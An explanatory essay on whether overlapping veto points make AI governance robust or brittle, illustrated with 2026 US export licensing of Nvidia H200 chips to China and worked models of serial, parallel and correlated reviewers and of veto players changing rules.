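# Whether Many Overlapping Veto Points Make AI Governance Robust or Brittle

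## What a veto point is and where AI governance has them

A veto point is a stage in a process at which someone can stop a decision. The governance of artificial intelligence (AI) has many. Governments license exports of the chips that AI models run on, review mergers between chipmakers, and in some places set conditions on the release of models. Any new law on these matters must be approved by committees, legislative chambers and a head of state. Several veto points often apply to the same act, and whether that makes the system robust or brittle is an old dispute about institutions that now extends to AI. A robust system keeps dangerous acts rare even when one reviewer fails, conditions change or someone tries to get around the rules. A brittle system works in the expected case but fails badly, or stalls, when one part fails or conditions change.

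### One shipment of chips

Suppose that in 2026 Nvidia, the American company that designs most AI chips, wants to send H200 processors to a customer in China. It needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department. BIS announced in *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that it would consider such applications case by case if they meet certain security requirements. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review the application (Reuters, 2026). An objection from one department can delay the licence but does not always block it, because disputes go up to interdepartmental committees and finally to the President.

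Nvidia must also ensure an adequate supply of chips in the United States, and a third party must review the H200s before they leave the country, according to Newsday (2026). According to a law-journal article, *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips are made abroad, so they have to enter the United States for laboratory testing and would presumably incur a 25 percent tariff on the way in.

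China can also block chips that the US has licensed for export. When Nvidia announced a US licence for a small number of H200s in February 2026, it was still unclear whether Beijing would let them in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China* (2026). A licence also doesn't require anyone to trade. Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s by December, as Faisal reported in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). A House committee's records list licences for more than 879,000 chips, with entries marked "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026).

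### Vetoes over acts and vetoes over rules

The term "veto point" comes from the study of legislatures. In *Institutions, Veto Points, and Policy Results*, Immergut (1990) asked why governments introduced national health insurance in France and Sweden but not in Switzerland, although doctors objected in all three countries. Immergut argued that a proposal needs agreement at several points along a chain, and that the chains differed between the countries. In Sweden, no later stage threatened the decisions of a government with a secure majority. French governments lacked stable majorities, so parliament could overturn their decisions. In Switzerland, opponents could force a referendum on a law that parliament had already passed.

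A veto point is a stage in the decision process, whereas a veto player is an actor. Tsebelis (1995), in *Decision Making in Political Systems*, defined veto players as the individuals or collective bodies who must agree before existing policy can change. For ordinary legislation, Greece has one veto player, its Parliament, and the United States has three: the House, the Senate and the President. The number can depend on the legislative procedure, as Tsebelis (2000) showed with a French case in *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis*. When President Mitterrand refused to sign the ordinances of a hostile parliamentary majority, the majority introduced the same measures as ordinary bills, which he could not veto.

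Both authors had lawmaking in mind. An official who refuses a licence for one crate blocks that shipment but leaves the law unchanged. A transaction veto is the power to stop one act, such as a shipment, a merger or a model release, while a rule veto is the power to stop a change in the rules.

A system can have many transaction vetoes and few rule vetoes, and US chip controls come close to this. Several bodies can block each H200 sale, but the Commerce Department alone issued the rule that loosened the policy in January 2026, after an announcement by President Trump. In November it tightened controls elsewhere with another rule, which requires licences for advanced chips sent to overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies, according to Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026).

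Congress is a slower route. By mid-July 2026 there was a move to put three chip-control measures into the annual defence bill, as Chow reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026). Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, did not signal support until 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the measures needed to go into the bill. No constitution gives a committee chair that power, but the textbook chapter *Veto Players* (2013) includes players who acquire their position through the political process, such as parties that join a coalition, as well as those who get it from a constitution.

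### The default outcome

Who a veto protects depends on the default outcome, which is what happens if nobody decides. Miller's *Veto Power* gives the example of a US President who neither signs nor vetoes a bill for ten days. The bill becomes law if Congress is still in session and fails if Congress has adjourned.

By default, the crate of H200s is not exported. A backlog at BIS or a quarrel between departments has the same effect as a refusal, so one more required approval favours restriction. This default outcome differs from the reviewers' starting presumption. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* (2026) explains that BIS reviewed these applications under a presumption of denial before January 2026 and has since judged them case by case. The change made approval more likely, but an unanswered application still results in no export.

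AI models in the United States are in the opposite position. A developer needs no federal licence to release one, so a restriction requires a new law, and each additional veto over legislation favours permission. Because rule vetoes protect whatever rule exists, vetoes in the same industry can work in opposite directions. The Defense Department's part in reviewing a chip sale favours restriction, while a senator able to keep the three chip bills out of the defence package was protecting the looser policy.

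A veto's strength also depends on how it is drafted. One of those bills, the AI Overwatch Act, would give Congress 30 days to block licences for certain advanced-chip sales. If Congress did nothing in that time, the licence would presumably stand. This is a transaction veto, but a weaker one than if Congress had to approve each sale, because busy legislators would let most licences through by default.

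### The supply chain and who can refuse what

Besides vetoes over finished chips, other governments can withhold the machines and materials needed to make them. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured the concentration of each step in the supply chain with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is 10,000 times the sum of the squared market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and a firm with 90 percent of the market contributes 8,100 (10,000 × 0.9²) by itself. US competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Akimitsu omits the squared shares of small suppliers that a source groups together, so the calculated values are lower bounds.

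| Step | Leading share | Index | Governments with legal power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | United States, over exports of American software |
| Lithography (extreme ultraviolet) | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | Netherlands, over exports; United States, where American technology is involved |
| Leading-edge fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | no figure | Taiwan, over exports; United States, where American technology is involved |
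| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest of three firms) | 4,174 | South Korea and United States, over exports |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | Taiwan, over exports; United States, where American technology is involved |
| AI accelerators (finished chips) | 86% (one firm) | no figure | United States, over exports; China, over imports |
| Data centres (cloud services) | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | United States, over the chips; host country, over land and power |
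| Models, by usage | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | In the United States, no federal licence before release |

The United States appears in almost every row because its export rules can apply to foreign goods made with American tools or software. A Taiwanese factory may therefore need permission from both the US and Taiwanese governments.

Lithography machines print the circuits on leading-edge chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the most advanced kind. Its exports already depend on Dutch licences. Under the MATCH Act, another of the three bills, ASML would also need US permission to service restricted tools in China, and allied governments would have 150 days to align their own controls. Fabrication turns the design into working silicon. Packaging then joins the processor to its memory, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does about nine-tenths of this work.

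At the data-centre step, a Chinese company can rent computing power abroad without importing a chip. The November rule, which takes effect 90 days after its issue, addressed this gap. Data centres also face refusals unrelated to AI policy. Akimitsu reports that a new power plant in the United States typically waits about five years to connect to the grid. The speed of these approvals therefore helps determine who can build.

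The last row differs most from the others. Chinese open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, accounted for about 66 percent of activity on the routing service OpenRouter in July 2026, compared with 33 percent for models from American developers. One platform is only a rough guide to the world market, but an American refusal at this step would leave users with plenty of other suppliers, whereas a Dutch refusal to supply a lithography machine leaves the buyer with none.

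### Why market power is not a veto

The firms in the table do not themselves hold vetoes. ASML can decline an order or raise its prices, but it cannot forbid anyone else to trade, and its refusal is a commercial choice that a better offer might reverse. The Dutch government can forbid ASML to deliver a lithography machine to a willing customer, and ASML's monopoly makes that ban effective.

China produces about 99 percent of the primary supply of gallium, a metal used in chips. Gallium's share of a chip's cost is close to zero, so a Chinese producer that doubled its price would barely affect the price of a chip. But cutting off the supply can stop production altogether, and the Chinese state had the power to do that. It put gallium exports under licence in 2023 and banned them to the United States in 2024.

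Market strength does not give a group a veto in politics either. Swedish doctors had the stronger market position in Immergut's comparison, with 1,120 inhabitants per doctor in 1959 against 710 in Switzerland, and well over 90 percent of them belonged to a single association. Yet they were the least successful of the three professions, because the Swedish system gave them no stage at which to block a bill. Immergut concluded that veto points lie in political systems and that there are no "veto groups" in society at large. Nvidia likewise has no vote in Congress, despite its 86 percent share of the accelerator market. When it wanted a similar chip measure removed from the 2025 defence bill, it had to lobby people who did have a say, and it had White House backing.

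### The case for layers and the case against

People who favour many vetoes argue that any one reviewer can make mistakes or give in to pressure. A trade official may miss a front company that a defence analyst would recognise, and a politician eager for a deal can lean on one department more easily than on four. Wrong approvals are also harder to reverse than wrong refusals. If BIS wrongly refuses a licence today, it can grant it next month, but nobody can recall chips from a foreign data centre or model weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Vetoes over changes to the rules are also defended because they make the rules more stable. Tsebelis notes that economists in particular want a state that can credibly commit not to change rules that private parties have relied on.

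The opposing argument is that an official who knows three more departments will examine a file may examine it less closely, and if the shipment turns out badly, each department can blame the others. Meanwhile, the applicant cannot tell which office to satisfy. The more serious objection concerns vetoes over rules, since a control written for one generation of chips suits the next poorly, and every actor who must agree to a revision can delay it. Tsebelis adds that where a political system cannot produce change, judges or bureaucrats may legislate themselves. A legislature with many vetoes could therefore end up with rules that very few actors had a chance to block.

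The two sides are partly talking about different things, since the first side's case is strongest for transaction vetoes and the second's for rule vetoes. Some of the remaining disagreement depends on what the existing policy is. Tsebelis observes that anyone who likes the existing policy will like stability, and is surprised how often people ignore this. The two sides also disagree about facts. Reviewers who rely on the same information may all make the same mistake, in which case four signatures are worth little more than one. It is also unclear whether reviewers check less carefully when others are also checking, and how much one more veto player slows a change in the rules.

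Evidence on these points can come in five forms. False approvals are dangerous acts that reviewers let through, and false refusals are harmless acts that they stop. Adding a required approval tends to reduce false approvals but increase false refusals, so a figure for one means little without the other. Delay is the time from application to decision, and it has to include applications that never receive one. Predictability is how well an applicant who knows the rules can predict the decision, and whether similar cases get similar treatment. Speed of updating is how quickly a rule changes after the technology changes or someone finds a way around a control. Predictability and fast updating can conflict. The Commerce Department rewrote its chip rules at least twice in 2026, which counts as fast updating, but an exporter planning a year ahead would have found the rules hard to predict.

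## Models of one decision that needs many approvals

### Seventy clearances in Oakland

In the late 1960s the Economic Development Administration, a US federal agency, tried to create jobs in Oakland, California, by financing public works and lending to businesses. It had the money, and hardly anyone opposed the aim, but after several years it had little to show. In *Implementation*, first published in 1973, Pressman and Wildavsky (1984) blamed the number of people who had to agree, a problem they called "the complexity of joint action". They counted 70 clearances, each being one participant's consent to one step. According to *The EDA in Oakland*, a later essay on the book, participants had to maintain their agreements as well as reach them.

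If each clearance has probability p, and no decision affects any other, the probability of getting all 70 is p⁷⁰.

| Chance of each clearance | Chance of all 70 | Number of clearances that makes success a coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.000016% (one in 6 million) | 3 |
| 90% | 0.06% (one in 1,600) | 7 |
| 95% | 2.8% | 14 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 69 |

On these assumptions the programme almost certainly fails, even though an official who expects nine people in ten to say yes would normally think its prospects good.

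Elinor Bowen replied in 1982 that officials can improve these odds. The tactics below are Bowen's, and the figures are illustrations. Officials can ask again after a refusal. If each participant agrees with probability 0.90, and a second request is independent of the first, the probability of getting any one clearance rises to 1 − 0.1² = 0.99. The programme's chance of getting every clearance then rises from 0.06 percent to 49.5 percent, and a third request raises it to 93 percent. Officials can also package clearances. If there are ten bundles, each with a 90 percent chance of approval, the programme has a 35 percent chance. Early approvals can start a bandwagon. If the first five participants agree with probability 0.90 and their consent raises everyone else's probability to 0.99, the programme has a 31 percent chance. Officials can also drop the parts of the policy that need the most consents.

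Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, raised the more basic objection that the probabilities have no empirical basis. Alexander also found that the result depends on the model's assumptions and computations, and that the model fits only one special case of how governments carry out programmes. The table shows how sensitive the result is. The programme is 18 times as likely to succeed when each approval has a 99 percent chance as when it has a 95 percent chance, but nobody could tell those chances apart after watching a handful of decisions. So the Oakland arithmetic is weak evidence of how often programmes fail. It does show that where every consent is necessary and every refusal is final, an extra clearance can only lower the chance of success.

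That is bad for a jobs programme, but it may be the purpose of a restriction on chip exports. An exporter can use Bowen's tactics to defeat the restriction by reapplying through another company after a refusal, putting a doubtful shipment in with routine ones, or getting the most lenient department to approve first and showing its approval to the others. But licensing reviewers have to block dangerous transfers and approve harmless ones, and the Oakland model can't represent that choice because it has only one kind of proposal.

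### Two reviewers and two kinds of error

Sah and Stiglitz (1984), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, assumed that everyone who judges projects makes mistakes, and asked how the arrangement of the judges affects the mistakes the whole organisation makes.

Suppose each reviewer approves a certain kind of project with probability p. In a hierarchy, two reviewers act in series. The second sees only what the first has approved, and both must approve, so the project goes ahead with probability p × p = p². In a polyarchy, the two act in parallel, and the first reviewer's approval is enough for the project to go ahead. If the first refuses, which happens with probability 1 − p, the project goes to the second, who approves it with probability p. The total probability of approval is p + (1 − p)p = p(2 − p).

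The parallel figure exceeds the series figure by 2p(1 − p), which is positive for any p between 0 and 1. Two reviewers in parallel therefore approve more projects, both good and bad, than two in series, so they make more false approvals and fewer false refusals. If reviewers never erred, p would be 1 for every good project and 0 for every bad one, and the arrangement would make no difference.

Academic journals work in parallel, since an author needs only one to accept a paper. Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, points out that two economics journals rejected Black and Scholes's landmark paper on the pricing of financial derivatives before one of the two accepted it. The paper would have failed if it had needed both journals' approval at the first attempt. Sah calls the parallel arrangement a second chance and the series arrangement a second hurdle,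 and warns that too few new ideas may be approved when a company's technical, marketing and financial staff can each veto a project.

The same algebra applies to chip transfers. Suppose three reviewers each stop 80 percent of dangerous transfers and wrongly stop 10 percent of harmless ones, and assume for now that their errors are independent. These rates are invented, so Alexander's complaint applies to them too, and what matters is how the results change with the assumptions. In series, where all three reviewers must approve, a dangerous transfer passes with probability 0.2³ = 0.008 and a harmless one with probability 0.9³ = 0.729. In parallel, where one approval is enough, a dangerous transfer is blocked only if all three reviewers stop it, which has probability 0.8³ = 0.512.

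| Arrangement | Dangerous transfers approved | Harmless transfers refused |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20% | 10% |
| Three in series | 0.8% | 27.1% |
| Three, of whom two must approve | 10.4% | 2.8% |
| Three in parallel | 48.8% | 0.1% |

The number of reviewers therefore doesn't show how strict a system is. Compared with needing approval from one department, an exporter faces a much stricter test if three departments must all agree, and a much looser one if it can apply in any of three countries and ship from whichever agrees.

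The classic defence of duplication in government uses the same mathematics. Martin Landau argued in 1969 that overlapping agencies can be a form of insurance. Landau borrowed a result of the mathematician John von Neumann, that enough spare parts can make a reliable system out of unreliable components. In a passage that Acquisition Talk's *Can defense acquisition become highly reliable* (2022) reproduces, Landau wrote that it takes "only arithmetic increases in redundancy to yield geometric increases in reliability". Jonathan Bendor developed the case formally in *Parallel Systems* (1985). In the example, one, two and three reviewers in series let through 20, 4 and 0.8 percent of dangerous transfers, so each addition divides the false approvals by five. (An engineer might call these reviewers parallel, because any one of them is enough to stop a transfer. They are in series as far as approval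 goes.)

For harmless transfers, the same three reviewers work like a small version of the Oakland chain, where each extra consent is another chance to fail. Landau's optimism is compatible with Pressman and Wildavsky's pessimism because his arithmetic describes how rarely a chain of reviewers approves something it should stop, while theirs describes how often it stops something it should approve.

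Managers deciding whether to launch a space shuttle can err by launching an unsafe one or by holding back a safe one. Adding a safety office with the power to stop a launch makes the first error rarer and the second more common. *Understanding the Challenger Disaster* (Heimann 1993) included both errors in Landau's theory and applied it to NASA before and after the loss of Challenger in 1986. Heimann's *Acceptable Risks* extended the comparison to the Food and Drug Administration and its handling of new AIDS drugs. Politicians told both agencies not to hold back valuable technology, but had little tolerance for accidents. No arrangement of a fixed set of fallible reviewers fully meets both demands.

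### How many reviewers are worth having

Whether the series or the parallel arrangement is better depends on what each error costs and on how common dangerous cases are. Let a be the share of applications that are harmless, g the gain from approving a harmless one and h the harm from approving a dangerous one. Reviewers approve harmless applications with probability p₁ and dangerous ones with probability p₂. In Sah and Stiglitz's model, two reviewers in series do better than two in parallel when

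p₂(1 − p₂)(1 − a)h > p₁(1 − p₁)ag.

If harmless and dangerous applications are equally common and the stakes are equal, this reduces to p₁ + p₂ > 1. The chip reviewers have p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.2, which add up to 1.1, so the series arrangement is slightly better.

Most applicants are presumably honest, though. If only one application in a hundred is dangerous, the parallel arrangement is better when h is less than about 56 times g, and the series arrangement is better when h is greater than that. The authors thought the conditions that favour the parallel arrangement were more plausible, but they had economic projects in mind. Someone who believes that a shipment could contribute to a catastrophe would put the ratio of h to g far above 56.

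The same method gives the value of each additional reviewer in series. The table is still based on one dangerous application in a hundred. Its last two columns show the harm from a dangerous transfer, as a multiple of the gain from one harmless transfer, above which the last reviewer added does more good than harm.

| Reviewers in series | Dangerous approved | Harmless refused | Harm that justifies the last reviewer | The same, if each review costs a tenth of the gain |
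|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% | 12 | 25 |
| 2 | 4% | 19% | 56 | 112 |
| 3 | 0.8% | 27.1% | 251 | 501 |
| 4 | 0.16% | 34.4% | 1,128 | 2,255 |

To justify adding each reviewer, the stakes must be 4.5 times as high as for the one before. The third reviewer sees a fifth as many dangerous transfers as the second did, because the second has stopped the rest, but nine-tenths as many harmless ones. In a thousand applications, ten of them dangerous, three reviewers stop about two more dangerous transfers than one reviewer would and refuse 169 more harmless ones.

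Sah and Stiglitz (1988) proved in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* that the best number of levels in a hierarchy falls when each evaluation becomes more expensive, and also when incoming projects are better on average. The second result implies that a licensing office that faces mostly honest exporters should use fewer stages than one that faces mostly smugglers. A single process for both groups of exporters will be too strict for one or too lax for the other.

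The paper notes that perfect decisions would be easy if review were free. Because 90 percent of reviewers approve a harmless transfer and only 20 percent approve a dangerous one, a huge committee that decided by majority vote would almost never be wrong, provided its members judged independently. The middle row of the earlier table shows this effect on a small scale, with both error rates lower when two approvals out of three are required than with a single reviewer. But if approval must be unanimous, a larger committee refuses more harmless transfers, however able its members are.

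Sah and Stiglitz also wondered why organisations are so often simple when a more elaborate structure could do better under any given set of conditions. They suggested that simple structures might be more robust when conditions change, because an elaborate one may suit one mix of projects and handle another badly, but they left this conjecture for later research to test. If correct, it would count against a system of many specialised checks designed around one kind of chip.

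### Reviewers who make the same mistake

The models so far treat reviewers' errors as independent. PTC's *Product Rule*, a page in a manual for reliability software, gives a counterexample in which an assembly with two equally strong components in parallel is dropped. A shock strong enough to break one component will probably break the other too, so multiplying their separate probabilities of failure is invalid. Engineers call this a common-mode or common-cause failure. In the protection system of a typical nuclear power plant, the calculated probability that all the redundant channels would fail from one cause was orders of magnitude larger than the probability that they would all fail separately by chance.

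In a licence review, a forged statement about who will use the chips could mislead all three departments at once. Suppose that in half of all cases the three reviewers judge as one, and in the other half they judge independently. When they judge as one, a dangerous transfer passes with probability 0.2, as if there were a single reviewer. Overall it passes with probability

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.104.

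So 10.4 percent of dangerous transfers get through, 13 times as many as if the reviewers were independent. Three independent reviewers deciding by majority vote would let through the same share but refuse only 2.8 percent of harmless transfers, while the correlated reviewers refuse 18.6 percent.

More generally, if the reviewers judge as one in a share c of cases, n reviewers let through 0.2c + (1 − c)0.2ⁿ of the dangerous transfers. As n grows, this total falls toward 0.2c. With c at one half, a fourth reviewer lowers the share from 10.4 to 10.1 percent, and even a hundred reviewers could not bring it below 10. If the reviewers judge as one in only a tenth of cases, three of them still let through 2.7 percent, more than three times the 0.8 percent that would pass if they were fully independent. Reducing c helps much more than raising n. If the three reviewers judged as one in a quarter of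 cases instead of half, 5.6 percent would pass. A department could lower c without adding a veto by using its own intelligence sources or inspecting the buyer's premises itself.

Reviewers can also share a source of funding. NASA briefly had an Office of Reliability and Quality Assurance in the early 1960s, and the human space flight programme funded it, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (CAIB), which investigated the loss of a second shuttle in 2003. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts. Approval from an office that depends on the programme it checks may add little independence. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that redundancy shapes how regulators assess complex technical systems in general. If so, an unchecked assumption of independence can carry over from the engineers' calculations into the regulators' judgement that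 a system is safe.

Reviewers may also change their behaviour when others join them. Sah explains that a reviewer in a parallel arrangement will typically set a higher bar than one in a series, because a project in parallel needs only one approval. Three reviewers in series can therefore sensibly each be more lenient than a single reviewer would be, since leniency at each stage offsets the build-up of false refusals. This means that the share of dangerous transfers that get past all three can't be found by cubing the 20 percent that one reviewer misses when working alone. If each of the three stopped only 60 percent of dangerous transfers, 6.4 percent would get through instead of 0.8 percent. If each stopped about 42 percent, the three together would do no better than the original single reviewer.

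Sah and Stiglitz did find conditions under which a reviewer's behaviour doesn't depend on the number of colleagues. Each committee member does best to vote by their signal if all members share one goal, each receives a simple good or bad signal, and the signals are right more often than wrong for both good and bad projects. The chip reviewers, at 90 and 80 percent accuracy, meet the last condition. But the proof only compares voting by the signal with voting against it, so it doesn't cover a reviewer who approves everything without looking. It also takes the quality of the signal as given.

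Ting (2003), in *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy*, criticised earlier work on redundancy for treating agencies' actions as fixed. In Ting's model, agencies choose how hard to work or what policy to pursue, and their goals may differ from those of the politician who set them the task. Agencies can therefore face collective action problems, where each would like another to do the work. Experiments are needed to measure how strongly real people rely on a second checker.

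### Transfers that avoid review

A smuggler does not apply for a licence. Suppose that a tenth of dangerous attempts use a route with no reviewer on it, and that all of these succeed. The other nine-tenths face the original three independent reviewers in series. The share of dangerous attempts that succeed is then

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 = 0.107.

So 10.7 percent get through, and reviewers' mistakes account for only 0.7 percentage points of that. A fourth reviewer would reduce the total to 10.1 percent. The licensing office's own records would still look excellent, because they would show 99.2 percent of dangerous applications stopped.

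With both weaknesses together, where a tenth of dangerous attempts avoid review and the reviewers judge as one in half of the remaining cases, 19.4 percent succeed. That is almost the 20 percent that one reviewer would let through if nobody could avoid review. The available repairs differ greatly in value:

| Change to the three-reviewer system | Dangerous attempts that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 19.4% |
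| Add a fourth reviewer | 19.1% |
| Cut the cases in which reviewers judge as one from half to a quarter | 15.0% |
| Cut the attempts that avoid review from 10% to 5% | 14.9% |

The fourth reviewer would also raise the share of harmless transfers refused from 18.6 to 22.2 percent. If the reviewers were fully independent, adding the fourth would cut false approvals by four-fifths.

These figures hold the number of evaders constant, which favours the fourth reviewer. Sah and Stiglitz argued that the way an organisation screens projects affects which projects people bring to it, since inventors tend to produce what has a chance of acceptance. Stricter licensing could deter some dangerous buyers altogether, a gain the table leaves out, but it could also lead others to smuggle instead of applying. In the system with both weaknesses, the fourth reviewer's benefit disappears if the added review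 moves about one in 300 dangerous attempts from the licensing office to the unreviewed route. If it moves one in 100, 20.0 percent of dangerous attempts succeed, which is more than with three reviewers. Some harmless buyers will also give up on a slow licence, or buy from a supplier in a country that doesn't require one.

The model assumes that the unreviewed route works every time. Customs officers and investigators catch some smugglers without needing a veto over licences. If they caught half, the route would add about five percentage points instead of ten.

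### Reviews in sequence and reviews at once

Three necessary approvals can come one after another or all at the same time. If the reviewers are independent, the two arrangements have the same error rates but differ in time and workload.

Suppose each reviewer independently takes 20 days in nine cases out of ten and 100 days in the tenth, for an average of 28 days. If three reviewers work in sequence and all approve, the application takes 84 days on average. If they start together, the applicant waits only for the slowest. The chance that at least one of the three is slow is 27.1 percent, so the average wait is 0.729 × 20 + 0.271 × 100, or about 42 days. Starting together halves the average wait, but more than a quarter of applicants still wait 100 days, and each additional reviewer raises that share. These review times are illustrative, and actual ones have to come from licensing records.

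Sequential review saves work because a refusal ends the process. In the original example, a harmless application goes through an average of 2.71 reviews (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) and a dangerous one through 1.24. Simultaneous review always takes three. When 99 applications in 100 are harmless, simultaneous review needs only about 11 percent more reviews, a fairly small increase in exchange for half the delay. If nearly all applications were dangerous, it would need more than twice as many, and sequential review would make more sense.

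Sah and Stiglitz reach the same ranking for cases where delay reduces the value of every accepted project. A committee whose members vote simultaneously loses least to delay, parallel reviewers lose more, and a hierarchy loses most. Parallel reviewers lose less than a hierarchy because a project that the first reviewer approves doesn't wait for the others. The committee's advantage shrinks if its members must talk to each other. If it takes one day to convey what a member knows, three members who each address the whole group need three days, and six need six. If they talk only in pairs, one conversation at a time, three members need six days and six need 30. Sah adds that such delays probably do more harm when conditions change faster.

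The order of review can also affect how independent the reviewers are. When departments review in sequence, the third knows that two others have already approved. Bowen recommended this bandwagon effect to people trying to get programmes approved. Departments that start together and record their views before comparing them cannot rely on each other's conclusions, although they may still be reading the same forged document.

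## Models and cross-country tests of changing the rules

The reviewers in these models apply a rule that someone else wrote. The people who must agree to change a rule may all fully understand the situation and still want different things. In his theory of veto players, Tsebelis starts from that disagreement and asks which changes everyone with a veto would accept.

### Three veto players on a line

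Suppose a scale of regulatory strictness runs from 0 (no restriction) to 10 (a complete ban). Each veto player has a favourite point on the scale and prefers whichever of any two rules is nearer to it. Three veto players favour 2, 4 and 7, and the existing rule is at 9.

The player at 7 is two points from the existing rule and will accept anything less than two points from 7, so any rule between 5 and 9. The players at 2 and 4 are further from the existing rule and would accept all of those rules as well as some laxer ones. The win set, which is the set of policies that every veto player prefers to the existing one, is therefore the range between 5 and 9. The new rule's position in that range depends on who proposes it. If the player at 2 can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, the rule drops to just above 5, whereas the player at 7 would offer 7.

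If the existing rule is at 5 instead, nothing can replace it. The player at 7 rejects anything laxer, and the players at 2 and 4 reject anything stricter. The same is true of every rule from 2 to 7, because moving it in either direction takes it further from at least one player's preferred rule.

A fourth veto player at 5 makes no difference, because any change that suits the players at 2 and 7 also suits anyone between them. In Tsebelis's terms, the existing players absorb the new one. But a fourth player at 8 would give up a rule at 9 only for one between 7 and 9, which halves the win set. The range of rules that nobody can change also widens to run from 2 to 8.

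| Veto players' favourites | Rules that nobody can change | Rules that could replace a rule at 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 only | 0 to 9 |
| Ten players spread from 4 to 6 | 4 to 6 | 3 to 9 |
| 2, 4 and 7 | 2 to 7 | 5 to 9 |
| 2, 4, 5 and 7 | 2 to 7 | 5 to 9 |
| 2, 4, 7 and 8 | 2 to 8 | 7 to 9 |
| 1 and 9 | 1 to 9 | None |

In this model, adding a veto player never widens the win set (the changes that every veto player would accept). But the number of veto players alone predicts little, because two at opposite ends of the scale protect more rules than ten who nearly agree.

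Policy stability, Tsebelis's term for this resistance to change, also depends on each body's voting rules. The higher the majority a chamber needs, the smaller its win set. In the US Senate, three-fifths of the members must vote to end a filibuster, so a major bill usually needs support from both parties. In the European Union, every government in effect had a veto in the Council of Ministers until the Single European Act of 1987 brought in qualified majority voting. Hundreds of laws followed, and the single market was complete within five years. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which governments coordinate their lists of controlled exports, still works by consensus.

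The line leaves out bargains across subjects. Ganghof (2003), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Veto Player Analysis*, notes that Tsebelis assumes players weigh every subject equally and cannot compensate each other. Without those assumptions, even many veto players could agree easily, because each could give way on the subjects they cared least about. Putting the chip measures into the annual defence bill allows such a trade, since a senator who dislikes them may still want the rest of the bill.

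### When the technology moves and the text does not

The scale measures how much a rule restricts, which can change even if the rule's text doesn't. For example, a control on chips above a certain speed would restrict less, and so move down the scale, if developers learned to train dangerous models on slower chips. It would restrict more, and move up, if ordinary laptops came to exceed that speed.

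Suppose a rule's strictness starts at 6, three veto players prefer 2, 4 and 7, and better software lowers it to 3. The player at 7 was one point from the rule and is now four points away, but the player at 2 vetoes any tightening, so the rule stays at 3 even though nobody voted for that. If it slides further to 1, all three players want a stricter rule, but the player at 2 will accept nothing above 3. The rule can therefore recover at most two of the five points it has lost. A single veto player at 4 would have reset the rule to 4 each time it moved.

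When a rule has an expiry date, the players compare a proposal with what will happen if the rule lapses. Tsebelis mentions budgets that carry over last year's amounts if parliament passes nothing. If a rule at 5 lapses and no restriction replaces it, the alternative to agreement is 0. The player at 2 then accepts nothing above 4, so lawmakers could not even re-enact the old rule. If a complete ban replaces the old rule instead, the alternative is 10 and the win set runs from 4 to 10. A sunset clause forces a revision, but whom the revision favours depends largely on the default outcome.

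Shifts in existing policy are also a problem for testing veto player theory. *The Veto Player Approach in Macro-Comparative Politics* (Jahn, 2013) describes veto player analysis as flawed when such shifts occur, and adds that changes in trade, unemployment or population often cause them.

### Agencies and courts when lawmakers cannot agree

Tsebelis concludes that courts and agencies may interpret a statute as they like within the range that the veto players cannot change. If lawmakers at 2, 4 and 7 cannot agree to change a rule at 5, they also cannot agree to reverse an agency that reads the rule as 6. An agency that wants 9 does best to stop at 7, because all three lawmakers would have a reason to overrule anything stricter. If a lawmaker at 8 is added, the agency can go to 8. If the only veto player were at 4, that player would reverse every reading except 4.

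Tsebelis cites the US Supreme Court's decisions on school desegregation and reproductive rights as examples of judges making policy that a divided legislature could not. The European Court of Justice made its most important decisions while member governments legislated by unanimity, and a 1996 study by Bednar, Ferejohn and Garrett found that it became less active after qualified majority voting was introduced in 1987. Susanne Lohmann found a similar pattern in Germany, where the central bank was more independent when opposing majorities controlled the two houses of parliament. Tsebelis chose these studies to support his argument, and other things also changed in Europe after 1987.

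Terry Moe and Michael Caldwell seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They compared Britain with the United States and argued that the American system, which has more veto players, produces extremely detailed laws that leave officials less freedom. Tsebelis replies that several veto players will write detailed instructions when they can agree on them, because they know how hard it will be to correct an agency later. When they cannot agree, they pass a vague law, which gives officials more freedom. The reply is plausible, but it makes the prediction depend on how far lawmakers agreed when they wrote the law, which is hard to observe.

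US chip controls fit the corollary fairly well, since the Commerce Department rewrote its rules twice in 2026 while bills on the same subject waited in Congress. Lawmakers sometimes give agencies such freedom on purpose. For example, the United States gave monetary policy to an independent agency instead of requiring the House, the Senate and the President to agree on it.

### Labour laws, deficits and inflation

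*Veto Players and Law Production in Parliamentary Democracies* (Tsebelis 1999), the best-known test of the theory, covers laws and decrees on working time and working conditions in 15 West European countries from 1981 to 1991. Tsebelis identified the significant ones and measured how far apart the governing parties stood on a left–right scale. Governments whose veto players stood further apart produced fewer significant laws. Governments that lasted longer produced more, as did those that differed more from their predecessors.

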